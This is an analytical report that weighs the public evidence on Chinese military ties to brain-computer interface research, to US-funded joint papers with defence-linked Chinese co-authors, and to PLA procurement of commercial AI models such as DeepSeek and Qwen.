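Civilian employers want the same people. In November 2024 Shenzhen's human resources bureau circulated a draft list of hard-to-fill posts in brain science and brain-machine engineering. In *NHP Co-Principal Investigator*, the Shenzhen institute i-BRAIN advertises for a scientist to run monkey experiments and develop interfaces. Its director is Charles Lieber, the former Harvard chemist, according to The Debrief's *Convicted Harvard Scientist Rebuilds Career in China Through Controversial Brain-Computer Interface Lab*. The Jamestown study cites Lieber as an example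 of Chinese recruitment, but wrongly says that his conviction covered the transfer of American-funded research to a Wuhan university. The jury convicted him of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

Two other pieces of evidence depend on the study's interpretation of Chinese documents. In early 2023 Qiyuan had a new department called 类生智能平台部, which the study translates as "bio-intelligence platform department" and treats as the first sign of work on joining biology to hardware. But 类生 literally means "resembling living things" and is formed like 类脑, "brain-inspired", so the department may work on AI modelled on living things, with no device attached to a brain.

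The study also lists biomedical and mechanical engineering among Qiyuan's "research goals" for 2025, citing a notice from the Harbin Institute of Technology. What seems to be the same notice, Qiyuan's *启元实验室与各高校博士生联合培养项目* (2024), lists them as degree subjects from which the laboratory accepts doctoral students. It gives the research areas as AI theory, hardware and software, complete systems, and testing and standards. None of the seven doctoral places for 2025 was in biomedical engineering. University of Science and Technology Beijing's *北京科技大学与启元实验室2026年联合培养博士研究生招生简章* (2026) lists another seven places, all in computer science.

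Some civilian laboratories are more open about their work on interfaces. For example, the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology (2026), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, includes new interface technology in its published aims. Qiyuan's silence could mean that interfaces are a small part of its work or that it prefers not to publicise them, though it would probably not name the subject on a public recruitment site if it were trying to hide it.

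### Missing profiles

The study found only a few people on MaiMai, a Chinese professional networking site, who named Qiyuan as a present or past employer. They were former junior staff, mostly interns and human resources workers. The study's summary says this suggests that some of Qiyuan's work "may be sensitive". The main text makes a much stronger claim, describing the same finding as "strict operational security".

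Researchers in secure public jobs may have little use for a networking site like MaiMai. The more than 50 doctoral supervisors from partner universities would naturally list their universities. Even if Qiyuan tells staff to stay off the site, it might do so to avoid American sanctions or to stop other laboratories from poaching them.

The lack of staff profiles at Qiyuan is stronger evidence of secret military work if few laboratories without such work share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five laboratories like Qiyuan does secret military work and that 90% of those have few staff profiles. Finding few profiles at Qiyuan would then raise the probability of secret work there from 20% to 27% if 60% of the other laboratories also have few, or to 69% if only 10% do.

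The study gives no comparison figure, but an analyst could get one by searching MaiMai for staff of the Pengcheng, Zhejiang and Purple Mountain laboratories, which the study also discusses. Qiyuan's contact with the PLA is well documented, but it is still a guess that the laboratory researches brain-computer interfaces for military use. A PLA contract, or a tender for equipment with a stated military use, would be much better evidence.

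### How CSET counted "non-therapeutic" research

CSET's March 2024 study, written with researchers at King's College London, covered brain-computer interface research across China. Hannas and colleagues looked for research that could improve healthy people's mental abilities. They asked two experts, Wang and the Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, to judge whether each paper showed "current or potential use" of interfaces for enhancement beyond restoring lost function.

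| Step | Papers considered | Papers kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, 2020 to 2022 | 1,562 | 106 | 106 |
| Papers gathered separately | Not given | 35 | 141 |
| Other work by key authors | 473 | 370 | 511 |
| Co-authors and cited references | 244 | 173 | 684 |
| Chinese-language papers by 30 leading authors | 25 | 25 | 709 |
| Final review | 709 | 663 | 663 |

The standard for including papers was looser in the third step than in the first. In the first step, both experts had to approve a paper, and only 7% passed. In the third, a paper was removed only if both experts rejected it, so 109 papers stayed in with only one expert's approval. The 663 papers are therefore a useful reading list, but they can't be used to measure how much Chinese research is non-therapeutic.

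The word "potential" also brought in a lot of medical research, because a better electrode could one day help a healthy person, whatever its designers intended. The collection includes work on wheelchairs, epilepsy monitoring and communication for people who cannot move. Hannas and colleagues explain that removing all medical research would have hidden the technology on which enhancement would depend. That is a sensible reason to include it, but it makes "non-therapeutic" a misleading label for the whole set.

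Tianjin University had the most papers, with 95, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 55 and Tsinghua with 52. The team also searched for patents and kept 114 of the 346 it found. Qiyuan is not among the 15 institutions with the most papers or the eight with the most patents. This is weak evidence about its current work, since the papers end in 2023, soon after it began hiring.

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology ranks tenth, with 24 papers. One of its most frequent authors, Hu Dewen, joined the PLA in 1986. A PLA hospital supported Nankai's monkey experiment. These records are far better evidence of PLA interest in brain-computer interfaces than the missing profiles at Qiyuan, although CSET deliberately left military applications out of its study.

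### The claim about cognitive enhancement

Hannas and colleagues conclude that Chinese research positions the country to achieve a "merger of human and machine intelligence". CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research”* says researchers and their funders see cognitive augmentation as "a primary goal".

NeuraMatrix, a brain-computer interface company that grew out of Tsinghua University, says it aims to increase the mental abilities of the general population. Gao Xiaorong, a Tsinghua professor who pioneered brain-computer interface research in China, said in 2023 that people would interact with superintelligence through these interfaces.

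CSET's evidence about the government is less clear. CSET cites official research ethics guidelines from February 2024 that define five types of interface research, including "augmentative" research on people with normal abilities. It calls this an unambiguous statement of a goal, but regulators have to define a type of research before they can set rules for it. The definition shows that officials expect such work and are prepared to allow some of it.

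The papers are mostly about measuring brain activity with EEG. Many try to detect emotion, attention or tiredness. Such detection could stop a driver from falling asleep, but it would not make the driver more intelligent. Riesenhuber says that brain-controlled drones are "gimmicks at this point" for healthy users because manual control works much better. But he thinks less invasive devices with high data rates are highly likely in the near future.

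Monitoring is a more immediate concern than enhancement. Riesenhuber thinks current data rates are high enough to extract private information about a healthy person's mood or attention. Some Chinese schools tried EEG devices that measured pupils' concentration, then stopped after criticism in the media.

### "Purported brain-control weaponry"

In December 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes on the Entity List. The academy belongs to the PLA, so its military link is clear, but what it was making is disputed.

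The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says that the twelve bodies were listed because they use biotechnology for military purposes, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". This one sentence covers all twelve, including a blood transfusion institute and a veterinary institute, so readers cannot tell which of them did brain research. The word "purported" also leaves open whether such weapons exist.

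The legal standard is fairly low. A committee of several departments can list a body by majority vote if specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The rule refers to a "body of information" but does not include any of it. The listing covers everything subject to American export rules, and the department refuses licences by default.

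A senior American official was slightly more specific, naming gene editing, human performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces as Chinese military interests in a Financial Times report cited by the Indian think tank CCAS. The Washington Times (2025) later described most details as closely guarded government secrets. The government may therefore have good evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

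The Washington Times (2021) filled some of the gap with three PLA texts from 2019. One, from the official military newspaper, discusses the possibility of taking over an enemy's "way of thinking" and intervening in the thoughts of enemy leaders. Another covers controlling machines by thought. The third describes "brain control technologies" at a state-owned defence electronics company, which include measuring neurons and translating their signals for a computer, as a brain-computer interface does.

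"Brain control" can mean using one's own brain to control a machine (脑控) or controlling someone else's brain (控脑). The Commerce Department did not say which it meant. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in WORLD's *Battle for the mind* that the academy itself uses the term for equipment that interferes with human consciousness in combat. If he is right, the academy's ambitions match the second, more alarming meaning. The Washington Times attributes none of its three texts to the academy, and none of them describes a working weapon.

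China rejected the listing. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on December 17, 2021* (2021), Wang answered a question about Xinjiang by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, but he did not mention brain control. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and said that China develops biotechnology for human well-being.

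### Medical trials and American military research

The Chinese trials that made news in 2025 and 2026 were for patients. Shanghai wants at least five invasive or semi-invasive products to go through clinical trials by 2027 and hopes for widespread clinical use by 2030, according to Beijing Review (2026). Several provinces already cover some interface treatments through health insurance, and consultants expect the Chinese market to reach 5.58 billion yuan ($809 million) by 2027. A laboratory therefore has good medical and commercial reasons to enter the field.

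The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, whose partners include the PLA's Academy of Military Science, helped to develop Beinao-1, an implant for patients who have lost the ability to speak. The implant's documented use is medical, but the PLA could learn from its electrodes and software.

American military funding is more explicit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for brain-controlled artificial arms for injured veterans. In 2018 it announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, a programme to build interfaces for able-bodied service members, and suggested controlling drones as one use. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels), a RAND study, assesses what the technology could do for American forces.

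The American programmes make it more plausible that the PLA wants similar devices, since both militaries have the same problem of directing many machines at once. DARPA publicly stated its programme's military purpose and named the research teams it funded. The public record contains no comparable direct evidence of a military purpose or a military funder for Qiyuan's brain research.

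## US-funded papers with Chinese defence-linked co-authors

Public evidence that a Chinese laboratory works for the military is often limited, so American investigators have also looked at whom Chinese researchers publish with. The best-known recent example is *Fox in the Henhouse*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP released in September 2025. The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged US Defense Department support and had Chinese partners. It concluded that the department had "very likely subsidized" the PLA's modernisation.

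People disagree about what a joint paper shows, though hardly anyone disputes that the papers exist. Several of the committee's figures depend on choices that are not apparent from the headlines.

### Three versions of the figures

The committee took its records from Dimensions, a commercial publication database. It then investigated the Chinese institutions and authors, mostly in Chinese-language sources, for ties to what it calls China's "defense research and industrial base".

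It announced the results in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money Used to Fund Chinese Military Apparatus* (2025). The Associated Press also had an exclusive story, which ran as *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025) in The Independent. The three accounts differ:

| | Report | Press release | Associated Press |
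|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Chinese partners | About 1,400 | More than 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Papers with defence-linked partners | Over 700 | About 800 | More than half |
| Grants | Over 300 | Not given | Some 700 |
| Value of the grants | Not given | More than $2.5 billion | More than $2.5 billion |

The main text of the report does not include the $2.5 billion figure or a method for calculating it. The figure's plausibility depends heavily on the number of grants. With 700 grants, the average would be about $3.6 million, and with 300 it would be more than $8 million, which is a lot for university research.

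### What an acknowledgement records

Dimensions gets some of its funding data from publishers and extracts the rest from papers' acknowledgements. *Impact of the 2022 OSTP Memo* (2022), an analysis of federally funded papers in the same database, describes how inconsistently authors name their funders. It cites a test on papers funded by the Dutch Research Council, in which Dimensions had funding information for only 81%. A search by funder will therefore miss some papers. It may also include papers to which the funder contributed very little, because authors often acknowledge money, equipment and advice in the same paragraph.

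An acknowledgement also does not mean that the Chinese author received American money. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), an earlier report by the committee's staff, explains in a footnote that the department typically pays a researcher to study a topic, and that researcher then works with others on part of the project or on one paper. Direct American payments to China are much smaller. The Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies gave Chinese entities a total of $28.9 million for research and development in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Funding to China for Collaborative Research*. Some of that paid for work on drugs and vaccines.

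In a few cases, the US money may not have gone to an American university. The committee describes two papers that the Navy's international research office helped to fund, one on robot swarms, written with Beihang University, and one on two-dimensional materials, written with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The committee does not name an American institution for either paper.

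### Counting whole grants

In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) examined 45 laboratories that they believe the Chinese state has designated for defence work. From January 2019 to July 2025, these laboratories published 1,793 papers with American institutions, and 313 of the papers acknowledged US federal funding. The researchers looked up the grant numbers on the US government's spending website and added up the grants, which came to $943.5 million. Jeffrey Stoff and LJ Eads also supplied data and software for the House report, so the two studies are not independent.

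Suppose a five-year grant of $3 million leads to 30 papers, one of which has a co-author at Beihang. An investigator who counts the whole grant would add $3 million to the total for that paper, while one who divides the grant equally among the papers would add $100,000. Neither number measures what China gained, which might be nothing or worth more than the grant.

Stoff and colleagues consider their total an underestimate because some papers give no grant number and some grants have no public record. The committee found the same gap in its own data. But counting whole grants inflates the total, probably by more than the missing grants reduce it. The researchers avoided the most extreme overcounting by leaving out the contracts for running national laboratories, which would have added a laboratory's entire budget because of a few papers.

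If the committee used the same method, the $2.5 billion is the total value of all the projects that produced at least one joint paper, not the cost of the joint work alone.

### What share of papers had Chinese partners

The committee did not compare its 1,400 papers with the total number that the Defense Department funded. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, publishes figures that allow a rough estimate. NCSES's *U.S. federal agencies cited in the funding acknowledgment section of S&E articles* (2026) lists 197,830 papers that acknowledged the department from 2002 to 2023. A second NCSES table lists 179,833 from 2002 to 2022. The difference is the number for 2023:

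197,830 − 179,833 = 17,997 papers a year

1,400 ÷ (2 × 17,997) = 3.9%

About 4% of the department's papers had a Chinese partner, and about 2% had one that the committee considers defence-linked. These estimates are rough because the agency extracted the two totals from its database, Scopus, at different times, and the committee used a different database. Averaging the 22-year total gives only about 9,000 papers a year, which raises the share with a Chinese partner to nearly 8%, but funding data for the early years were less complete.

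The small share makes it harder to describe the department's research as a whole as a channel to the PLA, though that share can still include serious cases.

### The lists behind "defence-linked"

The committee counts a partner as part of the defence base if it belongs to any of several categories. They differ greatly in what they reveal about an individual co-author:

| Category | Example | What it shows about the co-author |
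|---|---|---|
| PLA bodies | National University of Defense Technology | Works for the armed forces |
| State defence companies | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | Works for a missile maker |
| Designated defence laboratories | Xidian University's wide band-gap semiconductor laboratory | Works in a laboratory with a defence mission |
| Seven Sons of National Defence | Beihang University | Works at a university that does a lot of defence research |
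| Universities that SASTIND helps to run | Peking University, Tsinghua University | Works at a university that has an agreement with the defence industry agency |

The committee also counts the intelligence and security services as defence-linked, along with a second group of seven universities with roots in the arms industry. This group is separate from the better-known Seven Sons, which are Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

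The broadest category consists of 58 universities that SASTIND helps to run. Under it, a Peking University chemist counts as defence-linked regardless of research topic. This category probably accounts for much of the committee's total. *CCP on the Quad* cites a Naval Criminal Investigative Service study of about 5,000 papers funded by the Defense Department. More than 2,500 of them had defence-linked partners. Of these, only 85 involved the nuclear weapons complex, 94 involved the arms-industry universities and "hundreds" involved the Seven Sons. Even if "hundreds" means 999, more than 1,300 papers are left, and the SASTIND universities are the likeliest source of most of them.

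The committee sorts partners into two groups and wants the law to do the same. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker, which the committee recommends as a resource, grades institutions by risk, so a reader could treat Beihang differently from a university with one small defence laboratory. The tracker is meant to prompt a closer look at a partner.

A stricter definition gives a much smaller total. Stoff and colleagues counted only designated defence laboratories and found $95.8 million in Defense Department grants over six and a half years, even though they counted whole grants. That is about 4% of the committee's $2.5 billion for two years.

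Even the strict list involves judgement. Its most frequent partner, a powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University, contributed to 80 of the 313 federally funded papers. Stoff and colleagues say no authoritative current source uses the words "national defence" for the laboratory, and that they included it because of its work for the PLA. A few people can also account for much of the count. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had 56 of the funded papers, and most of its joint work came from one senior professor and a group at Central South.

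### How little of it is AI

*CCP on the Quad* sorts an earlier set of 8,829 papers from 2014 to 2024 by field. It places 695 papers (8%) under "AI and autonomy", compared with 25% under advanced materials and 20% under biology. *Fox in the Henhouse* covers a newer set of 1,400 papers but does not give a number for AI. If the share was the same in that set, about 110 of the papers were about AI, and perhaps half of those had defence-linked partners.

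The staff describe the "vast majority" of the 8,829 papers as research on dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. The paper counts for their 16 fields, which include biology and renewable energy, add up to exactly 8,829. The staff therefore placed every paper in a field they call strategic, so their classification could not have identified harmless research.

Two of the newer cases are close to AI. One is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the results are uncertain. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang and two American universities wrote it. A US Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" supported the work. The US military's interest is obvious, and Beihang's defence role makes it reasonable to ask why the Navy-funded researchers chose that partner.

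The other case, which is much weaker, concerns two papers by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen on how neurons in macaque monkeys respond during visual search. The committee's evidence against Pengcheng is that it runs facilities for practising cyber attack and defence and has military partners. That may be a reason to avoid the laboratory, but it has no evident connection with the research in these papers.

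Neither report counts papers on AGI, but *CCP on the Quad* includes a case study of an AI researcher with $30 million to $40 million in federal funding, a description that fits Zhu Songchun.

### The dispute over military-civil fusion

The case for treating whole universities as defence-linked depends partly on how well military-civil fusion works. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often wrongly described the policy as a finished system in which every company and university must hand its technology to the army. They considered it still largely an aspiration, which Chinese officials pursued through incentives and which bureaucratic obstacles had slowed.

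If they are right, a university's agreement with SASTIND is weak evidence of where a particular result will end up. But the policy could work poorly overall and still succeed in some laboratories, and Chinese officials have had five more years to improve it.

The investigators concede part of this argument. *CCP on the Quad* says fusion applies to every Chinese research institution but adds that military involvement "varies significantly". Stoff and colleagues also deny that every Chinese institution supports the military equally, and they call publication data "a crude measure" that reveals little about how people worked together. The joint papers between Xiamen University and Tencent also reveal little about this.

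The committee points out that research partners share unpublished knowledge as well as the papers anyone can read. Its strongest examples document such relationships directly. In one, a Duke University professor led a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, and trained researchers from that university who also worked on Chinese defence projects. The committee does not identify a specific transfer but says that know-how was "likely" diverted.

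In another case, the committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology. They credit the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons". The text reads like an award recommendation, so it may exaggerate. It is still much better evidence of military benefit than a shared byline, because it comes from the side that benefited. Both examples concern aerospace or materials rather than AI.

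### What ending collaboration would cost

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the SAFE Research Act alongside the report. The act would bar federal science funding for any project whose leader had been affiliated with certain types of foreign body in the previous five years. Affiliation would include teaching, advising and "other collaboration", so one joint paper might be enough to disqualify a project. Agencies could grant exceptions in the interest of national security.

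Scientists mainly object that the bill would punish people for their associations rather than for anything they had passed on. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) quotes a *Science* article on the group's warning that, without a clear definition of "affiliation", officials could enforce the ban arbitrarily and with bias. The forum linked this to the Justice Department's China Initiative. The committee replies that China targets people of Chinese heritage, and that the United States investigates conduct rather than ethnicity. That answers the charge about motive, but a rule based on past co-authorship would still affect researchers with Chinese colleagues and friends the most.

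The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, and its counterpart for public universities asked Congress to drop the bill. They prefer the Defense Department's project-by-project review. According to the American Institute of Physics, they argued that this flexibility lets Americans learn about fields in which China is "already leapfrogging the United States", and that agencies were losing many of the staff who carry out research security policy.

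The committee says nobody has tested the claim that Americans learn as much as they give away. It is right that there is no systematic study of defence research, but there is some evidence from medicine. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American scientists who had worked with partners in China to those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially on measures that included citations. This suggests that the investigations harmed American science. The study cannot show whether such harm would be justified in a field such as hypersonics, where collaboration could be more dangerous.

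The committee's criticism of the existing reviews is also persuasive. The committee reports that the department's branches do not share their risk assessments with each other and that the department aims to check only about 20% of awards after making them. An Air Force institute has identified dozens of Chinese defence laboratories, but the department's list of problematic institutions includes only six of them. Better reviews would address these failures without a ban on whole universities.

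### Law and policy since the report

Most of the collaborations in the report were legal. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 bars research funded by the Defense Department with institutions on the department's list, but not with everyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The House included the SAFE Research Act in its defence bill for the following year, but the Senate did not, and it was removed from the final bill in December 2025. Stoff and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass it in February 2026.

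The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a programme called SECURE to help universities protect their research. In a letter of 10 March 2026, Moolenaar alleged that several universities with SECURE grants had worked with PLA scientists. FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favours tighter controls, summarises the letter. The brief names the University of Washington, for papers on AI and other subjects, and Texas A&M University, for work on reconnaissance and imaging with the National University of Defense Technology. Moolenaar wrote that the universities may have broken their NSF contracts and export rules.

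These links are stronger than most of those in the 2025 count, because the partners are part of the army. Whether the universities broke their contracts depends on the terms and on when the work took place. Stoff and colleagues found 49 papers that Texas A&M researchers had written with Chinese defence laboratories since 2019, but only eight acknowledged federal funding.

In a January 2026 inquiry that bears more directly on AI, the committee alleged that Chinese defence universities had standing access to NSF's supercomputing networks. FDD reports that the news site NextGov/FCW confirmed this with screenshots of the access portal. Computing time would help a military AI laboratory, but the screenshots do not show whether anyone used the access or for what.

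## Military use of Chinese commercial AI models

Purchase records show what the PLA wants to buy and who has agreed to supply it, while joint papers show only who works with whom. The purchase records are usually the public evidence closest to showing military use. Reports based on them often treat three claims as one: that the PLA uses a company's model, that the company knowingly supplies the PLA, and that the company was built to serve the state.

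The claims are easy to confuse because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download these numbers and run the model on their own computers without telling the developer.

### From a notice to a delivery

PLA units advertise many of their unclassified purchases on a public procurement website. A purchase passes through several stages, and each proves something different:

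| Stage | What the public can see | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comments | Draft requirements | A unit is considering a purchase | Whether it will go ahead |
| Tender notice | Specification and conditions for bidders | A unit wants the product | Whether anyone can supply it |
| Award notice | The winner, the leading bids and often the price | A supplier has agreed to provide it | Whether the product arrives and works |
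| Delivery and acceptance | Usually nothing | The product exists and passed a check | Whether soldiers use it, and for what |

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of tender notices from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. The term "wish list" fits because a unit can request a system that nobody knows how to build.

The website also omits classified purchases, so it probably overrepresents translation tools and underrepresents weapons.

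### Who wins the contracts

CSET analysts McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) conducted the largest public study of PLA contract awards, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They searched award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 by keyword, then used language models to pick out the 2,857 that concerned AI or autonomous systems. Other language models extracted the bidders, winners and prices, and the analysts checked a sample by hand.

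The notices list 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at those with at least two contracts, using company websites and business registers. After they credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent organizations, 338 suppliers remained.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Share of contracts | Known value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
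| Firms that declare no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |

The number of contracts won by state-owned companies is an estimate based on the study's average prices. Their contracts were worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for firms with no declared state ownership. China Electronics Technology Group, a defence conglomerate, won the most contracts of any state-owned company, with 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth a total of $19.8 million.

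Universities and institutes outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons of National Defence won 224 contracts, or about 14%. Most of these winners were civilian universities. Although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates East China Normal University "low risk", the university won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for drones.

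The study also reports that CASIA won five AI-related contracts from the PLA in two years, which is better evidence about the institute than any list of its partners. One contract was for algorithms to process audio, and another was to study how AI could recognise magnetic anomalies, which can reveal a submarine. In the terms used for state links, these contracts are procurement. They show that CASIA sold AI work directly to the military, but not that the algorithms went into service.

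The 338 suppliers account for only about 56% of the contracts, and the study does not classify the rest, so firms with no declared state ownership could have won anywhere from 27% to 71% of all the contracts. The study reports that awards between May and December rose by 16% from 2023 to 2024, but its counts of 1,039 and 1,249 give a rise of 20%.

The category "no declared state ownership" is also broader than "private". It includes Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in which two provincial-level governments invested heavily. The top winner in the category, iFlytek Digital, used to belong to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

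The analysts also compared how often each type of supplier won when it bid. The rates were almost equal, at 61% to 63%, which they say challenges the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. This evidence is weak because notices name only the three best bids and the analysts selected suppliers that had won at least twice. Both facts raise the rates for every type of supplier and could hide a real difference.

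The known prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, a very small part of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The results still bear on the dispute over military-civil fusion, a policy that Kania and Laskai considered largely an aspiration in 2021. By 2024 at least 243 firms outside the declared state sector had each won two or more AI contracts from the PLA, so part of that aspiration had become routine. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused this, because China's technology industry grew quickly over the same years.

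### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

The awards study ends in December 2024, just before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model. Evidence for the period since then comes mostly from tender notices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025. These are a tiny share of the notices on the website where they appeared, which carries about 25,000 a day, but most of those purchases are unrelated to AI.

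CSET analysts found similar requests, which they describe in McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The newest collection appears in a report of 20 November 2026 by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives the details of several notices that the committees cite. Together, the CSET article and the committees' report include these:

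| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A "cyber range" for a unit in Anhui | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a research laboratory | DeepSeek-70B, Alibaba's Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
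| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

Both notices for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computers, list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. The PLA may have bought two similar systems, one unit may have advertised again after a failed tender, or one of the dates may be wrong. An analyst who counts notices without comparing their wording could count the same purchase twice.

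Other notices are for more obviously military systems. McFaul and Bresnick cite one for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles with DeepSeek and another for using it in "psychological attack" and propaganda. Many more are for office work that any large organisation might give to a chatbot. DeepSeek and Zhipu both say they aim to build AGI, but none of the notices in the table is for AGI.

The evidence that the PLA wants these models is strong, because the requests come from many units over almost two years and three groups of researchers found them. There is weaker evidence that the PLA is using them. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some pilot projects are under way, but according to IANS, the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed notices and patents itself but could not verify every tender the Jamestown Foundation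 had seen, according to *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, a reprint of its story.

Some of the requests may name DeepSeek because it was fashionable. After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese companies and government offices of all kinds announced that they had installed its models, and a procurement officer had good reason to put the name in a specification. A notice that accepts "DeepSeek or Qwen" suggests that the buyer wants any competent model it can run on its own servers.

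### What the tenders show about the developers

Defence contractors can typically sell the military a system built on a commercial model without the developer's help. If a unit wants a system that translates intercepted messages, for example, the contractor that wins the tender can download DeepSeek's model, connect it to the unit's files and install it on an isolated network. DeepSeek would receive no payment and might never hear of the project.

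American companies use Chinese models in much the same way. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, said they had not paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can likewise use Qwen without dealing with its developer, Alibaba.

News reports often fail to distinguish between military use of a company's model and the company's own conduct. Republic World (2025), citing the Jamestown Foundation, wrote that DeepSeek "has defence contracts" with the PLA and other bodies worth tens of millions of yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, however, describes tenders for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and other companies won the contracts.

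Some Chinese companies have clearly supplied the PLA knowingly. iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in two years, including one for a speech-processing and translation system, which is too many to have won without knowing the customer. Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001 drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. No comparable public record exists for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team.

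The third claim, that a developer was built for state ends, requires evidence about its founders, owners and instructions. According to CyberScoop, a House committee report of April 2025 offered some evidence about DeepSeek, noting that the company is part of a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state-linked research institute. Many technology companies in Hangzhou could be described the same way. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research, and this counts against the claim.

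In the November 2026 report, the committees' chairmen argue more broadly that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cite state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, subsidised computing and a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This is good evidence that the government supports the companies and wants to benefit from their success, but it does not show that the companies were founded for that purpose or that their models were designed for the army. Similarly, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not become part of the US Defense Department when it awarded them contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025.

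Some of the risks exist whatever the developer intends. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that published Kania and Laskai's paper, assessed seven Chinese developers and concluded that wide use of their systems gives the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It also found that the systems can already help with offensive cyber operations. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Use of the model does not show whether the attacker was a criminal or a soldier, since either could have downloaded it.

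### The visits to Zhipu

Zhipu is the only large developer for which the committees present evidence of direct contact with a military unit. They report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

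The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

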